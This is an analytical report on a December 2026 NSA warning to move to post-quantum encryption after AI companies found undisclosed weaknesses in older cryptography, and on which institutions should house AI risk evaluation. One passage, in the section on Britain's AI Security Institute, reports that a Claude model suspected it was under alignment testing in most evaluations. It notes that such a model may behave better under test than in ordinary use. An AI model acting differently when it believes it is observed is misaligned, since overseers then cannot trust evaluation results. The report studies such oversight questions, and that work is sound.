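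## The December 2026 encryption warning

Executive Order 14409 dealt with how well AI models can break into computers. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were also privately telling the government that unreleased models were making progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, but did not say which older methods had become weaker or why. Many cryptographers had stopped trusting the agency because of Dual EC, and it now wanted them to act on discoveries they could not examine.

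### From private talks to a public warning

The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused, and he did not name his sources.

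Rumours were circulating by late November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traced much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a passage quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

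Anthropic published its research on lattices the same day. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, had found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. He thought the result mattered mainly because it showed that structured lattices, which follow a regular pattern to save space and time, are weaker than unstructured ones.

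Many people confused this research with the findings behind the NSA's warning, which nobody has published.

| | Lattice research | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some of the older encryption in use today |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, since 30 November | No |
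| Danger | None with any computer now foreseeable | Not "immediate and widespread", according to officials |

On 2 December the NSA issued a press release and technical guidance for national security systems, which handle classified and other sensitive government information. The agency wrote that the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat", and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a calmer joint statement the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

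Within hours, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

The move to post-quantum encryption was already under way, but slowly. In June, President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish it. Their most important systems had to change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). National security systems also faced an NSA deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

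NIST published a short statement late on 3 December. British officials also confirmed that day that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the fullest account so far. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The White House circulated their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, who praised the cooperation.

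The most important facts were still missing. On 6 December, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or revealed whether the findings broke them completely or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

### What experts read into the guidance

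The best clue was a list of examples in the NSA's guidance. The agency told operators to record which algorithms they used and to look particularly for those missing from its approved lists. Its examples of these included every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. For systems that could not yet move to post-quantum encryption, it suggested P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. RSA, which shares its inventors' initials with the company RSA Security, is an older method whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

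Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, explained the list to other engineers within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He noticed that it implicated the 256-bit curves that protect most web traffic, both NIST's P-256 and the independently designed Curve25519. It also included a specialized kind of cryptography that mostly uses curves of about that size, but it did not include RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because the NSA had not mentioned any advance in quantum computers, he thought the attack probably ran on ordinary ones. He suggested officials had written "immediate and widespread" because the attack was barely practical and few organizations could afford it.

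Schneier (2026) drew the same conclusion about elliptic curves in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a real system. Breaking a well-chosen 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The real figure is secret, but suppose for illustration that someone found a way to do it in 2¹¹⁰. Cryptographers would call the curve broken because the new method would be about 260,000 times faster, but 2¹¹⁰ steps would still be far beyond any existing computer.

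A routine inventory could also explain the list. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the NSA had not described the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that it had approved none of them for national security systems. P-256 had been missing from the approved list since 2015, so an official preparing such an inventory would have flagged it even if nobody had discovered anything. The recommended stopgaps also came from the 2015 list.

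Valsorda's inference is probably right, since Schneier's source supports it and the companies confirmed that something in current use is weaker. But it had less independent support than the number of experts repeating it suggested, because Schneier quoted Valsorda's analysis at length and Bellovin called it the best he had seen.

### The NSA's guidance and NIST's silence

Soghoian said the NSA had been the most useful source of technical information, while NIST had contributed very little. In its statement, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up their migration and, by Soghoian's account, promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. He thought NIST's confidence referred only to the published lattice papers. NIST did not discuss the secret findings or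 link to the statement from its home page.

This was a serious gap, because P-256 is a NIST standard and civilian users look to NIST for advice. The NSA had written its guidance for operators of classified and military networks, who already knew its approved lists. Banks and hospitals had to work out from that guidance whether their encryption was affected. NIST may have known more than it published, since the AI testing centre that had heard from the companies is part of NIST. After 2013, NIST had regained much of cryptographers' confidence by working in the open, but that confidence was of little use in December because NIST gave people hardly any details to rely on.

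### Why experts took the advice seriously

Schneier was surprised at first, because he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms, which are newer and less studied than elliptic curves. The NSA's list persuaded him that the problem lay with the older methods. He also thought the agency "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". Bellovin inferred that an AI system had found a method good enough to threaten some curves but had made no progress on factoring, though he allowed for the happier possibility that AI had proved factoring to be inherently hard. Segal, who directs cyber policy research at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the warning in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* as a call to do something people had known about for a while and put off. He considered the coordination between AI companies and the government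 a good sign.

They had evidence besides the NSA's word. Two competing companies reported that they had separately found weaknesses. Both brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will be expensive and disruptive. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for urgent migration, but its confirmation adds less because it is part of GCHQ and works closely with the NSA.

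The advice was also easier to trust than the NSA's earlier proposals. Academics had designed the recommended algorithms, and researchers around the world had tried to break them during NIST's competition. Anyone who followed the advice would just be doing sooner what they already had to do.

The NSA even accepted a hybrid, the common combination of ML-KEM and X25519, apparently because it was the quickest option to deploy. The agency had previously favoured ML-KEM alone, which Bernstein considered suspicious. Valsorda called the change commendable and thought it made the agency's earlier explanation, that it wanted simpler systems, more believable. An agency with a secret way to break ML-KEM would gain nothing by letting people add a second algorithm. Still, X25519 uses one of the curves that he thought the discovery had weakened. If he is right, users of the hybrid now depend more on ML-KEM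 than the hybrid's designers intended.

People could take the warning seriously without treating it as an emergency for everyone. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he was not worried about someone reading his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. Rob Joyce, the agency's former head of cybersecurity, wrote that people were reading too much into the guidance and that migration was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

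### What sceptics suspected

Some doubted that much had been discovered. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, and it is consistent with what the companies later confirmed, since they did not claim to have cracked it.

Others suspected the NSA. A reader of Schneier's blog recalled its history of promoting systems with secret weaknesses and wondered whether AI analysis was now exposing them. Dual EC makes this a reasonable question, but a deliberate weakness is a poor explanation for the discovery. If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects Curve25519, which the NSA did not design. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) had also reported in October that work at Anthropic removed the old suspicion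 that the agency chose the seeds of NIST's curves to hide a back door.

It is much harder to rule out that the NSA had found the same weakness years ago and kept it secret. Wang (2026) suspected this in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, arguing that the agency could no longer keep the weakness to itself once AI models had proved able to find it. On his theory, the NSA and its closest allies may have been able to decrypt selected traffic from Signal, WhatsApp and the main browsers, at considerable expense.

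Wang's main evidence is the NSA's 2015 list of algorithms. Bellovin recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for post-quantum algorithms. Its new list dropped P-256 but kept the larger P-384, and people have speculated about the reason ever since. Wang found it significant that the algorithms on such an old list had apparently survived the discoveries of 2026.

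The change also has an innocent explanation. The NSA had previously allowed P-256 for information classified as secret but required P-384 for top secret, and the 2015 list applied the stricter rule to both. If the agency had known of an attack, it would have left American banks and civilian agencies exposed for 11 years. It could have accepted that risk, as it did when it used EternalBlue for more than five years while American companies ran vulnerable versions of Windows. If it believed rivals lacked the resources for the attack, it might have made the same NOBUS assumption again.

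### Whether the NSA already knew

Soghoian considered this the underlying question, and thought that only people with access to classified information could answer it. The NSA describes itself as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, but the most recent American codebreaking successes with detailed public records date from the Second World War. Snowden's documents revealed a great deal about hacking, bulk collection and back doors, but very little about what the agency's mathematicians could break. Soghoian presumed that hundreds of codebreakers must have achieved something in eighty years, which is plausible but does not show that they achieved this particular result.

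The NSA has good reasons not to answer. If it admitted that it had known, foreign governments would learn which of their old messages it might have read, and if it truthfully denied knowing, they would learn that those messages had probably been safe. Outsiders could not check a denial anyway, just as they could not check the one over Heartbleed. The NSA can therefore be expected to stay silent whether or not it knew, so its silence is not evidence that it did.

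If the companies eventually publish their methods, mathematicians might be able to judge whether the discovery needed ideas from the past few years or whether a large, well-funded team could have made it in 2010. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the NSA did so earlier, although both companies had tools that nobody had a decade ago.

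The answer matters because companies had already begun the migration but thought they had many more years to finish. If the NSA knew, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably would not have required it to warn the companies.

### The benefits and costs of temporary secrecy

There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret for now. Nobody can take back a published method for breaking encryption, and users may need years to replace the software and equipment that rely on that encryption. The government also feared theft, and detailed papers would give foreign agencies the methods without their having to steal them. If the talks began in the summer, the public received a warning within about six months, which compares well with EternalBlue.

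But secrecy before the warning helped only those who knew they had to prepare. A company without a briefing lost those months while adversaries kept recording its traffic, and no later upgrade can protect messages they have already copied. The secret may not last long either. Schneier expected restraint at OpenAI to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI also argued against limits on such research, since American laboratories are not the only ones. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is hard to reconcile with the reported request to pause, although a pause could still reduce the amount of dangerous work available to steal.

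Rumours filled the gaps in the official account. On the day the NSA recommended a form of RSA as a stopgap, Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He later told them to follow the NSA's guidance, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found unclear. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure". Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, fell to a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. Someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, inactive for almost 17 years, to newer and more secure kinds of address. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that by the end of the week the government and the companies were coordinating statements to calm people down.

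Soghoian worried most about hurried upgrades. He compared the coming work to the computer repairs made before the year 2000, but said it would lack the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can shut down an important system even if nobody attacks it, and he cited a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption network changes can cause.

As Soghoian understood it, the experts who had seen the findings could not correct the rumours because they were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they talked. Most of the public explanation in December therefore came from people making informed guesses. Senator Wyden had been similarly unable to disclose what he knew about Section 215.

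Officials could have named the affected algorithms while keeping the methods secret. Naming them would have told rivals where to look, which was a good reason for caution before 2 December. But once the NSA published its list, any competent foreign agency could make the same inference as Valsorda, and probably did so that day. Withholding the names after that gave little extra protection from such agencies, and it left a hospital's IT staff relying on cryptographers' blogs to decide which systems to replace first.

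## Where to house AI risk work: the arguments and the institutional models

The NSA was central to both the model reviews and the encryption warning of 2026. Few other bodies could match its skills, but its history made many of the people affected doubt its motives. Britain and the United States had already faced the question of whether codebreakers should also run cybersecurity. By the end of 2026, there were civilian and private alternatives for AI risk work as well.

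### The case for intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies already employ the experts. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. *Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan, 2019) described Britain in similar terms. Hannigan was director of GCHQ when the government created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside it. Before that, about 15 departments, agencies and police bodies believed they had a key role in cybersecurity, but very few of their staff had deep technical skills. The prime minister, David Cameron, told him that many departments joined the discussion after an attack but most of the questions went to GCHQ.

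The best reply is that a government can move its experts. The President's Review Group of 2013 wanted to transfer the NSA's whole defensive arm rather than build a new one. The agencies may also struggle to keep their lead in expertise. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reports that Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 to 2024, said the average age in the government's national security workforce was 47 and that 13.5 per cent could retire immediately. Even so, a civilian body has to compete with AI companies for the same few people, and the Commerce Department's testing centre had to do so on a small budget.

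An agency's expertise also affects which dangers it looks for. ITPro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime* reports that Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, thought its origins in GCHQ had encouraged it to focus on hostile states. Executive Order 14409 calls on the NSA to measure how well a model can hack, which is the subject the agency knows best. It takes other specialists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist its operators' control.

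The agencies also have information that civilians lack. Hennessey (2016), a former NSA lawyer, gave examples from the agency in *Good Defense is Good Offense*. Staff who intercept foreign messages may learn of an attack on American networks before it happens, and staff who study an intrusion may find traces that show the interceptors whom to watch. Someone judging an AI model's hacking skills likewise needs to know what Chinese or Russian hackers can already do without it. Hannigan wrote that foreign intelligence services accepted the NCSC because GCHQ owned it completely, and that they could not easily have dealt with a new civil service body. A civilian institute can get such information if some of its staff have security clearances, but the agency still chooses what to share.

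A company that discovers something dangerous needs a way to tell the government privately. In the summer of 2026, competing AI companies told the NSA about their progress on encryption months before the public heard of it. They also told the Commerce Department's testing centre, so they did not insist on dealing only with a spy agency. They may care more about whether the agency they tell can punish them. Hannigan and his colleagues resisted suggestions that the NCSC should become a regulator, partly because companies share less with regulators. If the administration has rejected models that the NSA examined, as VandeHei reported, the NSA has lost some of the advantage of not being a regulator.

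### Secret research and the nuclear precedent

Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish at once, whoever makes them. Supporters of secrecy often point to nuclear physics, where scientists began withholding results before the military told them to. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that from about 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One contained a measurement suggesting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. Nobody can tell how much withholding the paper mattered, but the physicists had a clear purpose, and most of those who had to keep quiet agreed with it.

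After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made secrecy compulsory for sensitive nuclear research, even outside government. Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect a constitutional challenge. American courts presume that a ban on publication is invalid unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1996 Bernstein, who later designed Curve25519, won an early case of this kind in a district court, against a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the law on software remains unsettled. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided the problem in December 2026 by voluntarily withholding their own findings.

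*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, which differ on secrecy. Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. He expected important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. On this view, secrecy gains some time but does not keep a rival far behind.

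Zaidi and Dafoe were more concerned about how secrecy affects the people who practise it. They studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international organization to control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Cold War tensions, fears about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy eroded support for the plan. They concluded that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

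The plan's failure is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy alone. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviewed, concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance, and more openness might not have changed that. The phone records programme is a clearer example of secrecy damaging deliberation, because no opposing lawyer saw its 2006 legal memorandum.

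### The case against

An agency that breaks into computers benefits when flaws in other people's systems go unfixed. The Review Group warned that NSA staff who find a way into a system may be reluctant to let anyone repair it. The group thought a change in technology had made this conflict worse. When the armed forces used their own equipment, commanders could secretly order their units to fix a flaw while the NSA kept using it against an enemy. Now that everyone uses the same products, officials can hardly warn millions of owners without also warning their targets. Officials who examine an AI model that finds flaws in common software face the same conflict.

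Hennessey disagreed that the NSA would favour attack. She argued that separate agencies would each fight for their own success, whereas a director responsible for both missions has to balance them. She also thought the balance usually favoured defence, because the value of new intelligence is uncertain, while a known flaw in American systems is a definite danger. But the NSA was still keeping the flaw behind EternalBlue secret when she wrote this. Her point about responsibility is stronger, since two agencies would still disagree and somebody would have to decide. A split would at least give the defenders their own chief, who could take the dispute to other departments.

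Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Academics discovered the problems with Dual EC, Rainbow and SIKE because they could read the designs, but people without clearances cannot repeat the NSA's tests of an AI model.

Defenders can reply that checking does not require publication. PCLOB's review of the phone records programme relied on secret files, and it worked because the members did not answer to the NSA and could publish their conclusions. By 2026, however, the Board had only one member. Officials also have a reason to limit the number of reviewers, since anyone with access could leak, as Snowden did while holding a security clearance.

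The Review Group wanted senior officials to revive the "Front-Page Rule" for decisions that have to stay secret. Under this rule, an agency should not do something in secret unless it could persuade the American people, after a leak, that the activity was necessary and wise. This is a good test of legitimacy because it makes officials think about the people affected as well as the law. Its weakness is that officials apply it to themselves, and those who approved the collection of everyone's phone records may well have thought they would pass.

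Distrust of an intelligence agency can also spread to its civilian partners, as NIST found after Dual EC. Ross Schulman asked in *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* (Just Security, February 2016) how anyone could create strong encryption standards inside an organization that spends heavily on breaking them. He wanted Congress to end NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA. Hennessey answered that NIST did not have to accept the agency's advice, and that the NSA had agreed to put its comments on standards in writing and make them public. Publishing the comments is a better remedy than asking people to trust the agency, because cryptographers can examine any comment they suspect. The NSA's advice on AI models has no such public record.

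### The NSA after 2013: a proposed split and a merger

In December 2013 the Review Group recommended splitting off the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, as a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group would have preferred to move the directorate to the Department of Homeland Security but expected Congress to resist. The members wanted the NSA to concentrate on foreign intelligence, under a director who did not also lead Cyber Command. They also urged the government to "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards" and to let officials use previously unknown software flaws only briefly and in rare cases. The 2017 disclosure charter, with its yearly reviews, is much more permissive.

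Obama did not split the NSA. Even before the President's Review Group had delivered its final report, the White House announced that one officer would keep leading both the NSA and Cyber Command, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016).

The NSA then did the opposite of what the group had proposed and merged its defensive directorate with the much larger one for signals intelligence, in a reorganization called NSA21 (NSA, 2016). *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* reported that the change would take two years (Volz, 2016). Michael Rogers, the director, complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two (Fortune, 2016).

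About 3,000 people worked in the defensive directorate and roughly eight times as many in signals intelligence. Some of the defenders feared that companies would stop working with them if they seemed to be part of the spying side. Hennessey thought the numbers were misleading, because many agencies are allowed to defend networks but very few are allowed to intercept communications, and interception also takes large numbers of linguists and analysts. That explains the difference in size, but a small group can still lose influence when it joins a large one. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That’s going to hurt its credibility*, accepted that the merger would use resources more rationally inside the agency but expected it to damage the NSA's reputation outside.

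In October 2019 the NSA gave defence a separate identity again by launching a Cybersecurity Directorate, which NSA's *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019) presented as a way to "reinvigorate" its defensive mission. The directorate still combined intelligence with defence, but it was meant to work more openly with companies. The NSA had reported software flaws before, but in January 2020 it publicly took credit for the first time, for a Windows flaw it had reported to Microsoft. Anne Neuberger, the directorate's head, described the change as "part of building trust", according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Gets a Patch Tuesday Assist from...the NSA* (2020). The disclosure helped Windows users, but nobody could tell from it how many other flaws the agency was keeping secret.

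The agency began another reorganization in September 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that current and former officials considered the 2016 merger a failure that had created more bureaucratic confusion. The new centres cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expected the elite hacking unit to join global intelligence, in a separate centre from the defenders.

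This brings back some of the separation that the Review Group wanted, but mainly to get intelligence to the armed forces faster. One general still leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but warned that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. He was by then on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies that had consulted the NSA about its discoveries.

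### The National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ

Britain tried a compromise by creating a public-facing centre within the spy agency GCHQ. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened formally in February 2017 and had about 740 staff two years later. It advises everyone from government departments to private individuals. It also leads the response to major attacks, and handled around 600 in its first year. Its chief executive sits on GCHQ's board and reports to GCHQ's director.

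Hannigan wrote that GCHQ's own culture was probably a greater obstacle than outside opinion. Many staff had seen a job in its old defensive branch as a step backwards, and GCHQ was even less used to publicity than MI5 or MI6. The new centre gave the defenders a public role and a well-known chief while the NSA was abolishing its separate defensive directorate. But GCHQ owned the centre completely, so the conflict of interest remained. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the secret part of the centre's work, so the public depends on a few members of Parliament to notice if spying has taken priority over defence.

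The evidence on whether people trust this arrangement is indirect. Hannigan recalled that some politicians worried about how industry would react after the Snowden disclosures, but that companies "universally" favoured a centre with deep expertise. He had helped create the centre and gave no figures. An early UK government survey found that 23 per cent of businesses and 32 per cent of charities had used the centre's information or guidance in the previous year. People can use free advice without trusting the agency behind it, although they would be unlikely to follow it if they suspected sabotage.

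*Trust without knowledge* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 2,068 British adults. Just under 60 per cent had high or moderate trust in the intelligence agencies, and 6.4 per cent had none. For comparison, the paper cited official figures showing that 27 per cent trusted the government and 56 per cent the police. Trust in the agencies had stayed steady over the previous decade, so any damage from the Snowden disclosures had not lasted.

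But few people knew much about the agencies they trusted. More than a quarter had not heard of GCHQ, and almost a fifth thought it had authority to break into private property in Britain. Those who answered more questions correctly tended to trust the agencies more, though education or an interest in the news may explain both their knowledge and their trust. The survey did not ask about the NCSC. The engineers who write encryption standards, whose distrust had mattered most after Dual EC, are too few to affect a national poll, so the survey could not measure their opinion.

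### Alternatives for AI

Outside the intelligence agencies, a government institute in a civilian department and private evaluators inside the AI companies also work on AI risk. There are also proposals for a regulator with legal powers. The table compares these three arrangements with the NSA and the NCSC.

| Arrangement | Who can see the evidence | Who can publish | Who may benefit from silence |
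|---|---|---|---|
| NSA model reviews | Cleared officials and, as far as they allow, the developer | The government | Hackers at the NSA who want to use a model or a flaw, and developers with bad results |
| NCSC | The centre and GCHQ, with a parliamentary committee overseeing secret work | The centre | GCHQ, if it wants to exploit a flaw |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff, as far as developers give them access | The institute | Developers, and ministers who want AI investment |
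| Evaluators inside companies | The evaluators, within agreed limits | The evaluators, after company redactions | The company, and evaluators who fear losing access |
| Regulators proposed in Congress | Government evaluators | The regulator, subject to secrecy laws | Developers, and officials who approved a model that later did harm |

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce it grew out of, and the institute works with the NCSC and the defence ministry's research laboratory. It can therefore get help from intelligence specialists without answering to the heads of their agencies.

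The institute releases its testing software for free and publishes many of its results, but withholds details that could help an attacker. Its first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour, but it has since been more specific. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that the institute examined before release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Outsiders need to know this because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

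The institute cannot force a developer to cooperate, however, so it has a reason not to publish anything that might lead a developer to withdraw access. Placing the work in a civilian department also does not guarantee openness. The Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its findings on frontier models in 2026 after the White House reportedly intervened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

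On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

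METR's first report on Anthropic, on 5 November, was a good test of the arrangement. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic had understated this acceleration in an August risk report. A company that controlled the conclusions would probably not have let an evaluator publish that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

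The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Examiners work for a public authority that can demand a bank's records, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. The three feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

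Still, unlike the NSA, these evaluators can examine a company's internal evidence and tell the public what they think of it without also having a mission to break into foreign networks. But they know less than an intelligence agency about foreign hackers, and they cannot stop a release.

### The regulators proposed in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would thus give a civilian department the power the administration had reportedly been using informally.

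The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to others. The evaluations would be closer to bank examination than METR's arrangement is, because a company could not ask the evaluators to leave.

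A regulator would have to act under a published law, and a company could normally challenge its decisions in court. Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that a system for approving models would need new legislation, because executive agencies cannot take on such a large power without clear authority from Congress. By that reasoning, an administration that blocked models after a voluntary NSA review would have a weak legal case unless it could rely on another law, such as the one on export controls.

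The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, and the experience of its testing centre had shown how easily a White House could influence such a body. Companies might tell a regulator less than they told the NSA, as Hannigan feared for the NCSC. A regulator would probably still need the NSA's help to judge hacking skills, and could come to depend on it, as NIST had for elliptic curves. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for independent experts and requiring the NSA to put its advice in writing, with a public version wherever possible.

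Speed is another difficulty. Mark and Scher warned that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The NSA and the White House had produced their framework in 60 days, partly because they did not have to publish a draft, answer objections or defend the result in court.
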